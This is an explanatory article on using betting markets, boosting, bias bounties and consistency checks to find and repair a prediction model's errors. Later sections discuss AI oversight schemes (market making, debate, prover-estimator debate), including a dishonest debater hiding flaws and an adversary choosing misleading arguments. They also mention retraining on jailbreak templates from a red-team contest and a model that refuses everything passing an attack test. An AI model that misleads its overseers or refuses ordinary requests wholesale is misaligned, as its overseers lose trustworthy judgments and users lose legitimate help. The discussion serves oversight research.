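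The market's total log loss is the sum of ln(1/p) over all messages, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. This loss can never exceed a bettor's by more than ln(1/w), where w is her starting share of the money, because her share becomes w × e^(market's loss − her loss) and cannot exceed 1. For the bettor who starts with 10%, the gap is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, however many messages arrive and even if an adversary picks the outcomes. Over 500 messages from the faulty group, the model's own scores would have an expected log loss about 77 nats higher than hers.

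Starting with little money is therefore only a mild handicap. One good bettor among 1,000 with equal money limits the market's shortfall to 6.9 nats. If she bets only on Portuguese messages, the same proof bounds the market's shortfall on those messages. Several specialists can each keep the price accurate in their own area, but the market can't supply knowledge that none of them has.

The theory assumes that bettors ignore their own effect on the price, which is unrealistic for someone with most of the money. It also assumes that they bet the growth-maximising stake, but many bet only a fraction of it. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that betting a fraction λ of that stake is equivalent to betting all of it while believing a mixture of one's own probability and the market's, with weights λ and 1 − λ. Each bettor's influence on the price then depends on their confidence as well as their wealth.

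A simulation gave 100 bettors fixed, random beliefs about an event that happened half the time. When the bettors staked the full amount, the price closely followed the event's overall frequency so far. When they staked a fifth of that amount, the price kept fluctuating and depended more on recent outcomes. This makes the price less accurate while the fraud rate is stable, but it could help when scammers change their methods.

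Market scoring rules learn in a related way, but from trades instead of outcomes. Chen and Vaughan connect them to no-regret learning, in which an algorithm assigns weights to several experts and aims to do almost as well as the best of them. In Weighted Majority, a standard algorithm, each expert's weight is proportional to e^(−ηL), where L is the expert's total loss so far and η is the learning rate. Under the logarithmic rule, the price of each outcome is proportional to e^(n/b), where n is the number of tickets traders hold on it. The two formulas match if each outcome is treated as an expert and each ticket a trader sells counts as a loss for that outcome. A larger b corresponds to slower learning.

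Because of this match, a limit on how much the sponsor can lose to traders is also a limit on the algorithm's regret, the amount by which it trails the best expert. For the logarithmic rule with N experts and T rounds, that limit is 2√(T ln N), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. Chen and Vaughan suggest that this helps to explain why market prices tend to be accurate. The explanation holds only if trades carry information, since the market maker learns just as readily from trades based on bad tips.

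### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Beygelzimer and colleagues' guarantee covers only the bettors who take part in the market. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to every betting strategy that a program can carry out in a reasonable time. The paper deals with uncertainty about mathematics and computation, such as whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. The answer is already determined, but someone who hasn't done the calculation still needs a probability.

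The market in logical induction sells a ticket on every sentence in a formal language, worth $1 if the sentence is true. A slow process that publishes theorems day by day resolves the bets. Each trader is a program that places orders every day, using computing time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the work, says that a trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

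The older Dutch book standard is much stricter. A bookmaker who knows one theorem the forecaster hasn't worked out can win money for certain, so only a forecaster who knew all of mathematics could pass. Garrabrant and colleagues instead require that no trader with limited computing power can keep winning forever. For instance, their market's prices come to give each distant digit of π about a 10% chance of being a 7, if no quick method predicts those digits.

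It isn't obvious that such prices exist, because traders can respond to the prices themselves. *Logical Induction* gives the example of a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, so its ticket is worth a dollar if priced below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. Something similar could happen in a fraud market if the company blocks every message priced at 50% or more. A scam that would certainly have worked would then succeed only if its price were below 50%.

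The solution is to require each trader's orders to be a continuous function of the prices, so a trader can't jump from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents. If it buys at a low price and sells at a high one, there is a price in between where it does neither. With many sentences at once, a fixed-point theorem similarly guarantees a set of prices at which a given trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

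The same set of prices has to work against all the traders at once. The algorithm works through a list of every efficient trader, including more of them in the market each day. It scales down any order that could take a trader beyond its budget, and gives traders further down the list less weight, so that their combined possible losses stay finite. It then combines their orders into those of one "supertrader" and finds prices at which the supertrader gains almost nothing that day. Since the supertrader could win without limit if any single trader could, these prices prevent every trader from doing so.

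Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It has to simulate an ever-growing list of programs, most of them useless, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. Under their definition, a trader who wins a million dollars and then never wins again hasn't exploited the market, so a fraud model could misprice every Portuguese message for ten years and still meet the standard. A sponsor with a budget and a deadline needs a much smaller set of bettors, along with limits on what they can win before the deadline.

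### AI systems as bettors

AI programs are well suited to be bettors because they can examine thousands of messages for a few cents' profit each. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) tested whether betting makes language models better at predicting other models' mistakes. Six models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic, and three others, from different companies, predicted whether each answer would be right. In half of the runs the predictors only said yes or no, and in the other half they also staked an imaginary currency at even odds. They saw their results after each of four rounds.

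Across 5,400 predictions per condition, the models were right 81.5% of the time when betting and 79.1% when not, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). From the first round to the last, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points with betting and 3 without. Part of the larger gain came from a worse start, since first-round accuracy was 75.3% with betting and 79.4% without.

The size of the stakes was more informative. Predictions backed by up to 1,000 coins were right 74% of the time, while those backed by 40,000 or more were right 168 times out of 170. A sponsor could use stakes like these to decide which claims to check first. The other runs didn't ask for any measure of confidence, so the experiment can't show whether asking for a probability would have worked as well.

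The bettors also multiplied their money almost sevenfold on average, but this is weak evidence of their skill. Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, and the other two answered 22% and 38%. Always backing the four and betting against the two would have been right 86% of the time, more often than the bettors were. Because the market opened at even odds, tickets worth 95 cents sold for 50. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* similarly remarks that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. A market that opened at each model's usual accuracy would have paid bettors only for knowing which questions the model would get wrong.

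Forecasting world events is a harder test. Metaculus' *FutureEval* offers developers $175,000 a year in prizes for bots that answer questions on subjects such as politics, technology and health. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the top ten bots with ten professional forecasters. The professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots.

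A team of all 274 bots did no better than a team of the top ten, scoring 12.08 points per question below the professionals. The comparison favors the top ten if they were chosen for their results in the same season, but it still suggests that a sponsor shouldn't simply average every entrant's forecasts. In a market where bettors fund their bets from their winnings, the weaker bots would lose money and influence.

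A system can also match good forecasters without being able to beat a market price. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best systems now roughly match superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, on its benchmark. But *The copier line*, an analysis of the same benchmark, found that of 527 forecasters who were shown a market price, 442 did worse than if they had copied it, and none demonstrably did better. A trader who only matches the current price earns nothing under a market scoring rule. The prices in that analysis came from markets where people had already traded, though, and a fraud model's untested scores should be easier to beat.

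Running many copies of one AI system may not help much if they all see the same information. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) organised copies of Claude Opus 4.6 into five kinds of team and gave them the same 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no web search. After a correction for multiple comparisons, no kind of team was significantly more accurate than another. The sample was small and the copies worked together instead of trading, so this is only indirect evidence about markets. For the fraud model, a sponsor would probably learn more by giving one bettor payment records and another customer service reports than by entering 100 identical bettors who have read the same messages.

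## Turning winning bets into repairs

A market can supply a better fraud score for each message, but only while people keep trading. Developers usually want to change the model so that it gives the better score without the market. Boosting does this by adding each profitable betting rule to the model.

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, explain boosting with the example of a gambler who wants a program that predicts horse races. His favourite expert can't write down a complete betting strategy but, given the data for a particular set of races, can offer a rule of thumb, such as backing the horse that has recently won the most races. The gambler has to choose which races to show the expert and then combine the rules into one prediction.

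### Boosting as a repeated game

Freund and Schapire's algorithm, AdaBoost, replaces the expert with a training program called a weak learner. To sort messages into fraudulent and legitimate, it works like this:

1. Every labelled message starts with the same weight.
2. The weak learner finds a rule that does at least slightly better than a coin toss on the weighted messages.
3. AdaBoost lowers the weight of each message the rule got right, so its mistakes count for more in the next round.
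4. After many rounds, all the rules vote on each message, with more votes for the more accurate ones.

Suppose the first rule is wrong about 30 of 100 messages. AdaBoost multiplies the weights of the other 70 by 30/70, which brings their total down to 30, the same as the total for the mistakes. Under the new weights, the rule is right exactly half the time.

The weak learner is like a bettor who stakes money on every message at even odds, in proportion to the message's weight. Its first rule wins 70 units and loses 30. After the reweighting, the same bets would only break even, so it has to find a new pattern, just as a trader needs a new idea once the price has moved to reflect her old one.

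The training error falls quickly if the weak learner keeps winning. If every rule is wrong on at most ½ − γ of the weighted messages, then after T rounds

share of training messages the vote gets wrong ≤ e^(−2γ²T)

About 920 rounds are enough to bring the training error below 1% if the rules are right 55% of the time (γ = 0.05), and 230 are enough if they are right 60% of the time. AdaBoost works without an advance estimate of γ, and one unusually good rule lowers the bound on the final error.

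Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, describe the same process as a repeated game. The booster chooses weights that make the messages hard to classify, and the weak learner replies with a rule. John von Neumann proved that the best result each player can guarantee is the same whoever commits first. So if the weak learner has a winning reply to every set of weights, some fixed weighted vote of its rules must be right about every message. The number of rounds needed to find such a vote grows in proportion to ln(n)/γ², where n is the number of messages. The method is closely related to the Weighted Majority algorithm behind some market results, but it moves weight towards messages that the rules have got wrong, whereas a market moves money towards forecasters who have been right.

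The weak learner has to do better than a coin toss on every possible weighting, which the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) calls a strong assumption. It fails in fraud detection when two messages have identical features but only one is fraudulent, because the booster can put half the weight on each, and then every rule is right exactly half the time. Even without such pairs, Freund and Schapire expect later rules to be less accurate, because the weights move further and further from ordinary traffic.

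The coin-toss standard also has to change when some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose missing a fraud costs $9 and a false alarm costs $1. A random guesser minimizes the worst-case average cost by answering "fraud" 90% of the time, which costs an average of 90 cents whether or not the message is fraudulent. *Of Dice and Games* (2024) proves that any learner that can always beat 90 cents can be boosted until its cost is close to zero. A learner that only matches 90 cents may be no more useful than random guessing.

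### Corrections for probabilities

A fraud model needs a form of boosting that corrects exploitable error without trying to remove noise. Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*, show how to get one from bets. Take all the messages with the same score p, and suppose a bettor buys M tickets on each, where M can vary with the message's features. Let G be her average gain per message and S the average of M². If the developer changes each score from p to p + ηM, the average squared error falls by

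2ηG − η²S

This reaches its maximum, G²/S, when η = G/S. Any bet that makes money on average at a given score therefore yields a correction that improves the model.

In the fraud example, half the traffic has a score of 10%, and a tenth of those messages belong to the faulty Portuguese group. A bettor who buys one ticket on each message in the group has G = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and S = 0.1, so η = 0.2. The correction raises the group's score to 30% and leaves the other scores unchanged. Squared error falls by 0.004 among the messages with a 10% score, or 0.002 across all traffic. A bettor who can't identify the group and buys a ticket on every message with a 10% score has the same G, but S = 1. Her correction raises all those scores to 12% and reduces squared error by only a tenth as much.

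Conversely, if the target model is calibrated but a rival has lower squared error on the messages with a particular score, a bettor can profit by buying tickets in proportion to the rival's predictions. Her average gain is at least half the difference in squared error.

For each score, the algorithm uses a standard training program to fit a new model to the messages with that score, then replaces the old predictions with the new ones. It rounds the predictions to a fixed set of values and repeats these steps until squared error stops falling. At that point, the resulting model is multicalibrated with respect to everything the training program can express.

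Whether the model is then also Bayes optimal, with only noise left, depends on the training program. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that Bayes optimality requires a program that, wherever the true fraud rate varies within a set of messages, can find a rule that beats the best single number for the whole set. In the earlier example of ten coin-flip features, a program that can examine only nine features at a time can't do this. Adding more groups doesn't guarantee Bayes optimality either. A model that gives every message the average fraud rate can pass an approximate test on a huge number of randomly chosen groups.

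*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta uses on hundreds of models. Engineers list the features that matter, such as language and account age, but don't have to define any groups. A program then builds decision trees that use those features and the model's current score to predict outcomes. Each round changes the scores, and messages that share a new score may still have the wrong probability, so the program runs again. On six of 11 public datasets, stopping after one round more than doubled the remaining multicalibration error. On some of the largest datasets, 20 to 35 rounds worked best.

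In live tests, MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of 27 Meta models than Platt scaling, a standard method that adjusts all scores with a single curve. On another Meta platform, it improved the log loss of 88.7% of 120 models. It made a few models worse. Engineers investigated a sample of these and found mostly mistakes in how people had set up the data, such as training and test sets from different populations.

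MCGrad sets aside some labelled data and stops when another round would increase the error on it. If the first round doesn't help, it keeps the original model. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues confirm in experiments that this early stopping is necessary (*On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, 2026). They also prove that the smallest correction made in the first T rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. Under that bound, making that correction ten times smaller could take a hundred times as many rounds, but corrections shrink much faster with squared error and suitable trees.

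### Repairs from outside bettors

A boosting program can find only the patterns its designers allowed it to express. The bias-bounty algorithm of Globus-Harris and colleagues lets outsiders supply the corrections. Each correction is a pair (g, h), called a certificate of sub-optimality, in which g selects a group and h makes better predictions for that group than the current model does.

The sponsor first measures on a holdout set how much the certificate would lower the average error. For the Portuguese fault, this value is 0.002. The sponsor chooses a threshold ε and accepts a certificate if its measured value is at least ¾ε. If there is enough data and bettors learn only whether the sponsor accepted each certificate, every accepted certificate has a true value of at least ε/2, and the sponsor accepts every certificate whose true value is more than ε.

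The amount of data that guarantees this is

65 × ln(2U/δ) / ε³

where U is the number of submissions and δ is the acceptable risk that the guarantee fails. Because of the logarithm, going from 1,000 submissions to a million requires only about 65% more data. But the ε³ makes small faults extremely expensive to check. For 1,000 submissions, a 5% risk and ε = 0.002, the formula gives about 86 billion labelled messages. A real sponsor could manage with far fewer, since the proof allows for the worst case. In a holdout set of 10,000 messages, the improvement from the Portuguese certificate would be almost five standard errors above zero, which is convincing for one certificate written in advance.

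Once the sponsor accepts a certificate, the repaired model uses h for messages that g selects and the old model for all others. Each new certificate goes in front of the earlier ones, which produces a decision list. A message goes down the list until it reaches a group it belongs to, so only one h has to run. This works with any kind of model. For a chatbot, g could select questions about Portuguese tax and h could be a different chatbot.

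If the model's error starts at L and every repair lowers it by at least ε, there can be at most L/ε repairs, because the error can't fall below zero. When errors are between 0 and 1, this limit is at most 1/ε. If the fraud model's squared error starts at 0.08 and each repair lowers it by at least 0.002, there can be at most 40 repairs, or 80 if the holdout check accepts some that lower it by only 0.001.

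The same argument limits what the sponsor can spend. If it pays $10,000 per unit of squared error removed, the bettor who finds the Portuguese fault earns $20. Total payments can't exceed $10,000 × 0.08 = $800, however many people take part, and should be much lower because most of the 0.08 is noise. If the Portuguese fault is the only exploitable error, the sponsor pays $20 and the search ends.

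Overlapping groups complicate this. Suppose a later certificate covers all messages sent at night and lowers their scores to 2%. The update may improve the model overall, but if a fifth of the Portuguese group arrives at night, their scores drop from a correct 30% to 2%, and the squared error in the group rises by about 0.016. To catch this, the sponsor's software checks after every update whether an earlier version of the model did better on any group already in the list. Here it would find the version from before the night update and add an entry that sends the whole Portuguese group back to it.

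Such a repair is itself a certificate, so it has to pass the same threshold and counts towards the same limit. In this case it is worth about 0.0008, so it would fail with ε = 0.002. Globus-Harris and colleagues guarantee only that a group's error stays within ε/μ of its best past level, where μ is the group's share of the data. For the Portuguese group that margin is 0.002/0.05 = 0.04, as large as the original improvement. A sponsor who sets the threshold just low enough to accept the Portuguese fix therefore has no guarantee that it will last. Lowering ε to 0.0005 would narrow the margin to 0.01 but, by the formula, would take 64 times as much data.

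Results can also depend on the order in which certificates arrive. In one experiment, Globus-Harris and colleagues predicted employment in New York from census data and submitted models for the same 11 demographic groups in two orders. The final overall error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points, but the error rates for Black residents differed by 6.5 points. The sponsor's check measures progress across all the data, so it can accept very different outcomes for a particular group.

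### A competition with 6,914 submissions

*Diversified Ensembling*, by Globus-Harris and colleagues, reports a test of the scheme with 139 students at an American university over about a month in 2023. Teams of students predicted the incomes of people in southern US states, using 485,906 census records. They submitted each certificate both to a shared model, which the course staff had already trained well, and to their team's private model, which at first predicted little more than the average income. Grades depended mainly on a team's report and its private model, with extra credit for improving the shared one.

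The teams submitted 6,914 certificates, 3,137 of them from one team that had automated its search. About 20, from 11 teams, were accepted into the shared model, and one team made the first seven updates. (The paper gives the number of teams as both 45 and 46, and the number of accepted certificates as both 19 and 20.) On fresh test data, the shared model had a final loss of 17,010.49, compared with 17,012.32 for the best team's private model. These are probably root-mean-square errors in dollars, the measure the assignment specified. If so, pooling everyone's work improved on the best team's typical error of about $17,000 by about $2.

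The shared model led by 48 instead of 2 on the data used to decide which updates to accept, apparently because some accepted updates had fitted quirks of that data. The comparison with the teams is also uneven because the staff's model gave the shared model a head start. When Globus-Harris and colleagues replayed the competition with a lower threshold for accepting updates, the model overfitted, and with a higher one it missed useful improvements.

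Models accepted certificates more often when students had chosen the groups by hand than when automated searches had found them. The acceptance rates were 25.8% and 13.6%, leaving out the team with 3,137 submissions. These rates must mainly describe the private models, which received 896 updates in total. The difference doesn't prove that people are better at finding faults, because submitting another automated guess takes almost no effort and students may have submitted only the manual ones they believed in. But only three of the 19 certificates accepted by the shared model were automated. In a smaller class trial the year before, teams that combined manual and automated methods also did better than those that relied on algorithms alone.

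Some students looked for errors in the wrong groups. When they used sex to define a group, they chose women 96% of the time, often because they expected discrimination to affect pay. But a model may still predict women's income accurately if it has learned that they earn less. Students probably chose other groups by mistake. All 95 certificates that used hearing loss selected people without it, perhaps because the census codes "no" as 2 instead of 0.

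Most teams found nothing that improved the shared model, and progress became harder as the month went on. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest paying more for later improvements to keep people interested. But this would raise the sponsor's maximum payout. If the price for the fraud model could rise from $10,000 to $50,000 per unit of error, that maximum would rise from $800 to $4,000.

### When the labels are wrong

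Boosting treats every disagreement between a rule and a label as the rule's mistake. If a resolver accidentally labels a legitimate message as fraud, good rules will be counted as wrong on it round after round. When each rule is wrong 40% of the time, AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each correctly classified message by two thirds. After ten rounds, a message that every rule got wrong has 58 times the weight of one that every rule got right.

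Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved that this can ruin the result. AdaBoost and many related algorithms minimise a convex potential function, a penalty that grows at a steady or increasing rate as a mistake gets more confident. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates their theorem that, for any such penalty and any rate of random label flips below 50%, there is a classification problem on which minimising the penalty does no better than guessing. Without the flipped labels, a simple weighted vote could solve the same problem perfectly.

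*A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) uses a version of their example with 21 yes-or-no clues, where a simple majority always gives the right answer. All 21 clues are right in the easy cases, but only 11 are right in many of the hard ones. If someone flips the label of an easy case, all 21 clues appear wrong, so that case gets a large weight, while each hard case has a small one. The algorithm changes how much each clue counts to reduce its penalty on the flipped cases, and then gets hard cases wrong.

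The theorem is narrower than people often suggest. *What killed the Convex Booster ?* (2022) collects descriptions of it from later papers, several of which say that convex boosting can't cope with label noise. A more careful one says that convex boosting fails on some problems when the final model is a weighted vote. One remedy is BrownBoost, whose non-convex penalty can level off, so the algorithm stops putting more effort into hopeless cases. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in which this helped.

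Wrong labels can also corrupt a bias bounty. Suppose the resolver gets 10% of labels wrong at random. A group in which 10% of messages are fraudulent will then appear to have a fraud rate of 18%, made up of 9% real frauds and 9% mislabelled legitimate messages. In the fraud example, the model correctly gives 45% of the traffic a score of 10%, and a bettor could submit a certificate that raises all those scores to 18%. This would reduce the squared error on the holdout set by 0.45 × 0.08², or about 0.0029. At $10,000 per unit, the sponsor would pay $29 to make its model worse. A bigger holdout set wouldn't help, because its labels would contain the same kind of mistakes.

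### Retraining on the failures people find

Red teams and contests that pay for single mistakes give the developer a list of failures instead of certificates. The developer can add these failures to the training data and retrain the model, but this can make the model's scores less accurate on ordinary traffic.

Suppose the fraud model was trained on 10,000 messages, and someone submits every message it scores at 10%. As before, the sponsor confirms 600 missed frauds, 150 in the Portuguese group and 450 among the correctly scored messages. The developer adds a second copy of each missed fraud to the training data. The Portuguese group now has 300 frauds in 650 messages, or 46%, and the other group has 900 in 4,950, or 18%. A model that learns these frequencies will score both groups too high. Its exploitable squared error will be about 0.0043, more than twice the original 0.002.

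The distortion comes from keeping the frauds and throwing away the legitimate messages submitted alongside them. If the developer adds copies of all 5,000 submissions, the frequencies stay at 30% and 10%, and the model can learn the right scores. AdaBoost also gives extra weight to mistakes, but it keeps the earlier rules in the vote, so no single round of distorted data determines the final answer.

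Even when the frequencies are accurate, the failures people look for can differ from those that occur naturally, as the *Beat the Machine* experiments suggested. A developer who retrains on contest entries should therefore measure the effect on ordinary traffic separately, using a random sample drawn independently of the contest.

For language models, the developer also has to check whether a repair covers more than the exact wording someone reported. If the developer trained a model on all 63 variants of the attack template from the second Gray Swan contest and tested it on the same ones, the model could pass by memorising them. It would be better to train on some variants and test on the rest, along with attacks by people whose work was not in the training data. The developer would also need to test the repaired model on ordinary requests, since a model that refuses everything would pass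 the attack test.

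## Settling bets when the right answer is unknown

Boosting and bias bounties need labelled data, but for some questions nobody has the labels. Many fraud victims never complain, nobody can check a forecast about 2035 until 2035, and tax advisers may never agree about a contested deduction. A sponsor of bets on such questions has to base payments on something other than the right answer. It can pay bettors for exposing contradictions in the model's forecasts, or for arguments that change what a person is expected to conclude. It can also score traders against later forecasters, or let bettors submit the evidence that settles the question.

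### Contradictions

When a model's forecasts can't all be right, a bettor can profit without knowing which ones are wrong. Suppose the fraud model also estimates the chance that a message comes from a hijacked account. For one message, it gives a 40% chance that the account is hijacked, a 50% chance of fraud if it is, and a 10% chance of both. The first two numbers imply a 20% chance of both, so at least one of the three is wrong.

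Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure a contradiction by how much an arbitrageur, a trader who exploits inconsistent prices, is certain to win from it. If the prices never moved, even the smallest contradiction would be worth an unlimited amount. They therefore treat each forecast as the opening price in a market with the logarithmic rule, which pays b × ln(new probability/old probability). In the example, the arbitrageur does best by moving the three forecasts to 35.7%, 40% and 14.3%, which fit together. With b = $1,000, the bets pay:

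| What is true | Bet on hijacking | Bet on fraud if hijacked | Bet on both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked, fraud | −$113.33 | −$223.14 | +$356.67 | +$20.20 |
| Hijacked, no fraud | −$113.33 | +$182.32 | −$48.79 | +$20.20 |
| Not hijacked | +$68.99 | no bet | −$48.79 | +$20.20 |

The total is the same in every row, so the sponsor can pay the $20.20 at once and never investigate the message. If a model gives probability a to one event, c to a second event if the first happens, and d to both, the guaranteed profit is

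−2b × ln(√(acd) + √((1 − ac)(1 − d)))

This is zero when d = ac and grows as the forecasts move further apart.

Checks like these can find mistakes even in systems that people can't judge directly. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change who is winning. Yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). A program that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many of the larger ones as random sampling did.

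Language models contradicted themselves far more often. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability of an event and, separately, of its opposite. In 10.9% of pairs, the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. When the researchers told the model to consider both questions together, that share fell to 2.9%, but the share of large disagreements between reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

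Paleka and colleagues checked newer models' forecasts against ten rules of probability. They counted a set of forecasts as a failure if it guaranteed an arbitrageur a profit of at least 0.01b, which is about the profit available when a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. On the three-forecast rule in the example, OpenAI's o1-mini failed on 41% of sets built from real prediction-market questions and 66% of sets built from news articles.

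Models that broke this rule more badly also tended to forecast less accurately. The correlation between the arbitrageur's profit and the model's squared error was 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. Other rules were less informative. The correlations for the rule about an event and its opposite were 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions. The study covered only a few models, and some of the correlation may reflect that stronger models are better at both forecasting and following the rule.

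Forecasts can be consistent and still wrong, like the fraud model's forecasts for new accounts writing in Portuguese. Even a model that answered 50% to every question would pass several of the ten consistency checks.

Removing contradictions doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions, finds the arbitrageur's corrected prices, and returns the corrected answer to the original question. The forecaster became more consistent on the rules used for the corrections, but neither its consistency on other rules nor its accuracy reliably improved.

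The hijacking example suggests one reason. The arbitrageur's profit equals the improvement in the three forecasts' combined log score, so replacing all three always helps overall. But if the 40% and 50% were right and only the 10% was wrong, the correction would make two good forecasts worse to improve the third. Unlike a winning bet on the outcome, a contradiction doesn't show the developer which way to move a score, only that some score has to move.

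Someone also has to confirm that the questions are related in the way the bettor claims. Two versions of a question may differ in a detail that justifies different answers, and Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed such cases among their reworded questions. Checking how questions are related is usually much easier than finding out who will win an election in 2035. A sponsor could therefore use contradictions as an easy first test, as long as it doesn't assume that a model that passes is accurate.

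### A person's final opinion

For questions that need judgment, a sponsor could settle bets by what a person thinks after hearing the relevant arguments. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposes training two models to do this. One, called M, predicts the person's final opinion. The other, called Adv, acts as a trader and earns more the further its arguments move M's prediction. For a yes-or-no question, training works like this:

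1. M predicts the probability that the person will end up answering yes.
2. Adv writes an argument intended to change that prediction as much as possible.
3. M reads the argument and makes a new prediction.
4. They repeat this until M's predictions stop changing.
5. The person reads all the arguments and gives an answer, which determines how well M's predictions scored.

Suppose nobody has complained about a message, so an investigator has to judge it from its text. M initially estimates a 10% chance that she will call it fraud. Adv points out that its link imitates a bank's address, and M's estimate rises to 60%. Adv can now earn more by arguing the other way, so it points out that the bank itself registered the address, and the estimate falls to 15%. After training, the developer discards Adv and uses M, which should immediately predict the opinion the investigator would reach after hearing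 all the arguments.

M's prediction is the market price. If the price is stable, no argument that Adv can find would move it much. The method assumes that Adv acts only to increase its next payment.

Hubinger based market making on debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human picks the winner. Hubinger expects market making to consider arguments for every plausible answer, rather than just two.

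Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that debate can handle much harder questions than market making. Suppose a judge wants the sum of 1,024 numbers but can add only two at a time. In a debate, one side states the total and the sum of each half. The judge checks that the two halves add up to the total, and the other side picks the half it disputes. After ten rounds of halving, they reach a single number that the judge can look up. In market making, the judge has no reason to believe Adv's claim about half the list, so Adv needs about 1,000 arguments to build up the whole sum.

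Shah compared market making to NP, the class of problems whose answers have a proof short enough to check, and debate to PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is larger.

Hubinger replied that market making could solve the problem if Adv were allowed to cite M's predictions. Adv could cite M's sums for the first and second halves, and the judge would only have to add them. If M were wrong about a single number, Adv could profit by showing the judge that number. Once M is right about single numbers, Adv can use those predictions to correct M on pairs, then on groups of four, and so on. If Adv can no longer profit anywhere, M must give the right total immediately.

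Shah answered that the judge would then be trusting M on questions she can't check, including early in training, when M is often wrong. M's errors could also support one another. If M believes 2 + 5 = 8, Adv can use this to argue that 8 − 5 = 2, and the second mistake can then support the first. An arbitrageur would find no contradiction. Hubinger thought a judge could in principle insist that every argument rest on smaller questions, but Shah doubted people could do this in practice. Outside mathematics, it is often unclear which questions are smaller. Someone arguing about a tax deduction might cite the purpose of the law, and then cite similar deductions as evidence of that purpose.

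In a debate, the other side can point out that an argument is circular if the argument is short enough to fit in the transcript. But a dishonest debater can also make an argument so complicated that neither side can find the flaw. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to address this problem. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The estimator needs probabilities that the prover can't successfully challenge, much as M needs a price that Adv can't move, but the estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. Their guarantee for honest provers applies only to arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

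Shah's other main concern was that Adv looks for the arguments that move the prediction most, which may not be the most relevant ones. If M had to predict the sum of 100 numbers, Adv could say that two picked at random were 20 and 30, suggesting a total of 2,500, when it had really picked two of the largest and the true total was about 1,000. Hubinger replied that Adv would gain nothing in the end if a later argument could expose the trick. He also proposed letting Adv question the earlier version of itself that had made the argument. Shah pointed out that the rebuttal has to fit within the number of arguments the judge will read. If every answer, including the right one, has some argument against it that would sway the judge, M's predictions may never settle.

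A prediction can also settle for a bad reason. One commenter suggested that Adv's first message might persuade the judge to accept an answer and read no further, a problem that affects debate too. Another asked what M would do if an educated person in 1690 were asked whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about this for centuries without settling it, so M would have to predict an endpoint far beyond any it had seen in training. Hubinger said he couldn't predict how a neural network would handle this. He also accepted that some false arguments might remain more convincing than any true one, even after the judge had heard every reply.

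### A trial without the person

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version on 16 language models, using prompts instead of training. In each run, copies of one model played both M and Adv. M gave an answer with a probability, Adv argued against it, and M answered again. Each run ended after ten answers, or sooner if M's last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The researchers compared the accuracy of M's first and last answers on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics.

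Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set and fell in the other 22. The table shows the change in percentage points for four of the models.

| Model | Common misconceptions | Moral dilemmas | General common sense | Moral common sense | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 8B | +13.7 | +12.0 | +14.7 | +11.3 | +18.2 |
| Llama 70B | +17.0 | +4.3 | +1.2 | −1.4 | −1.6 |
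| GPT-4.1 | +2.5 | +1.6 | −1.2 | +1.7 | −0.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.9 | +1.1 | −0.5 | −3.0 | −2.6 |

Medium-sized models usually gained the most. Gho and colleagues suggest that the smallest models can't make good use of the arguments, while the largest have less room to improve. They also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate improved some models more relative to their starting point.

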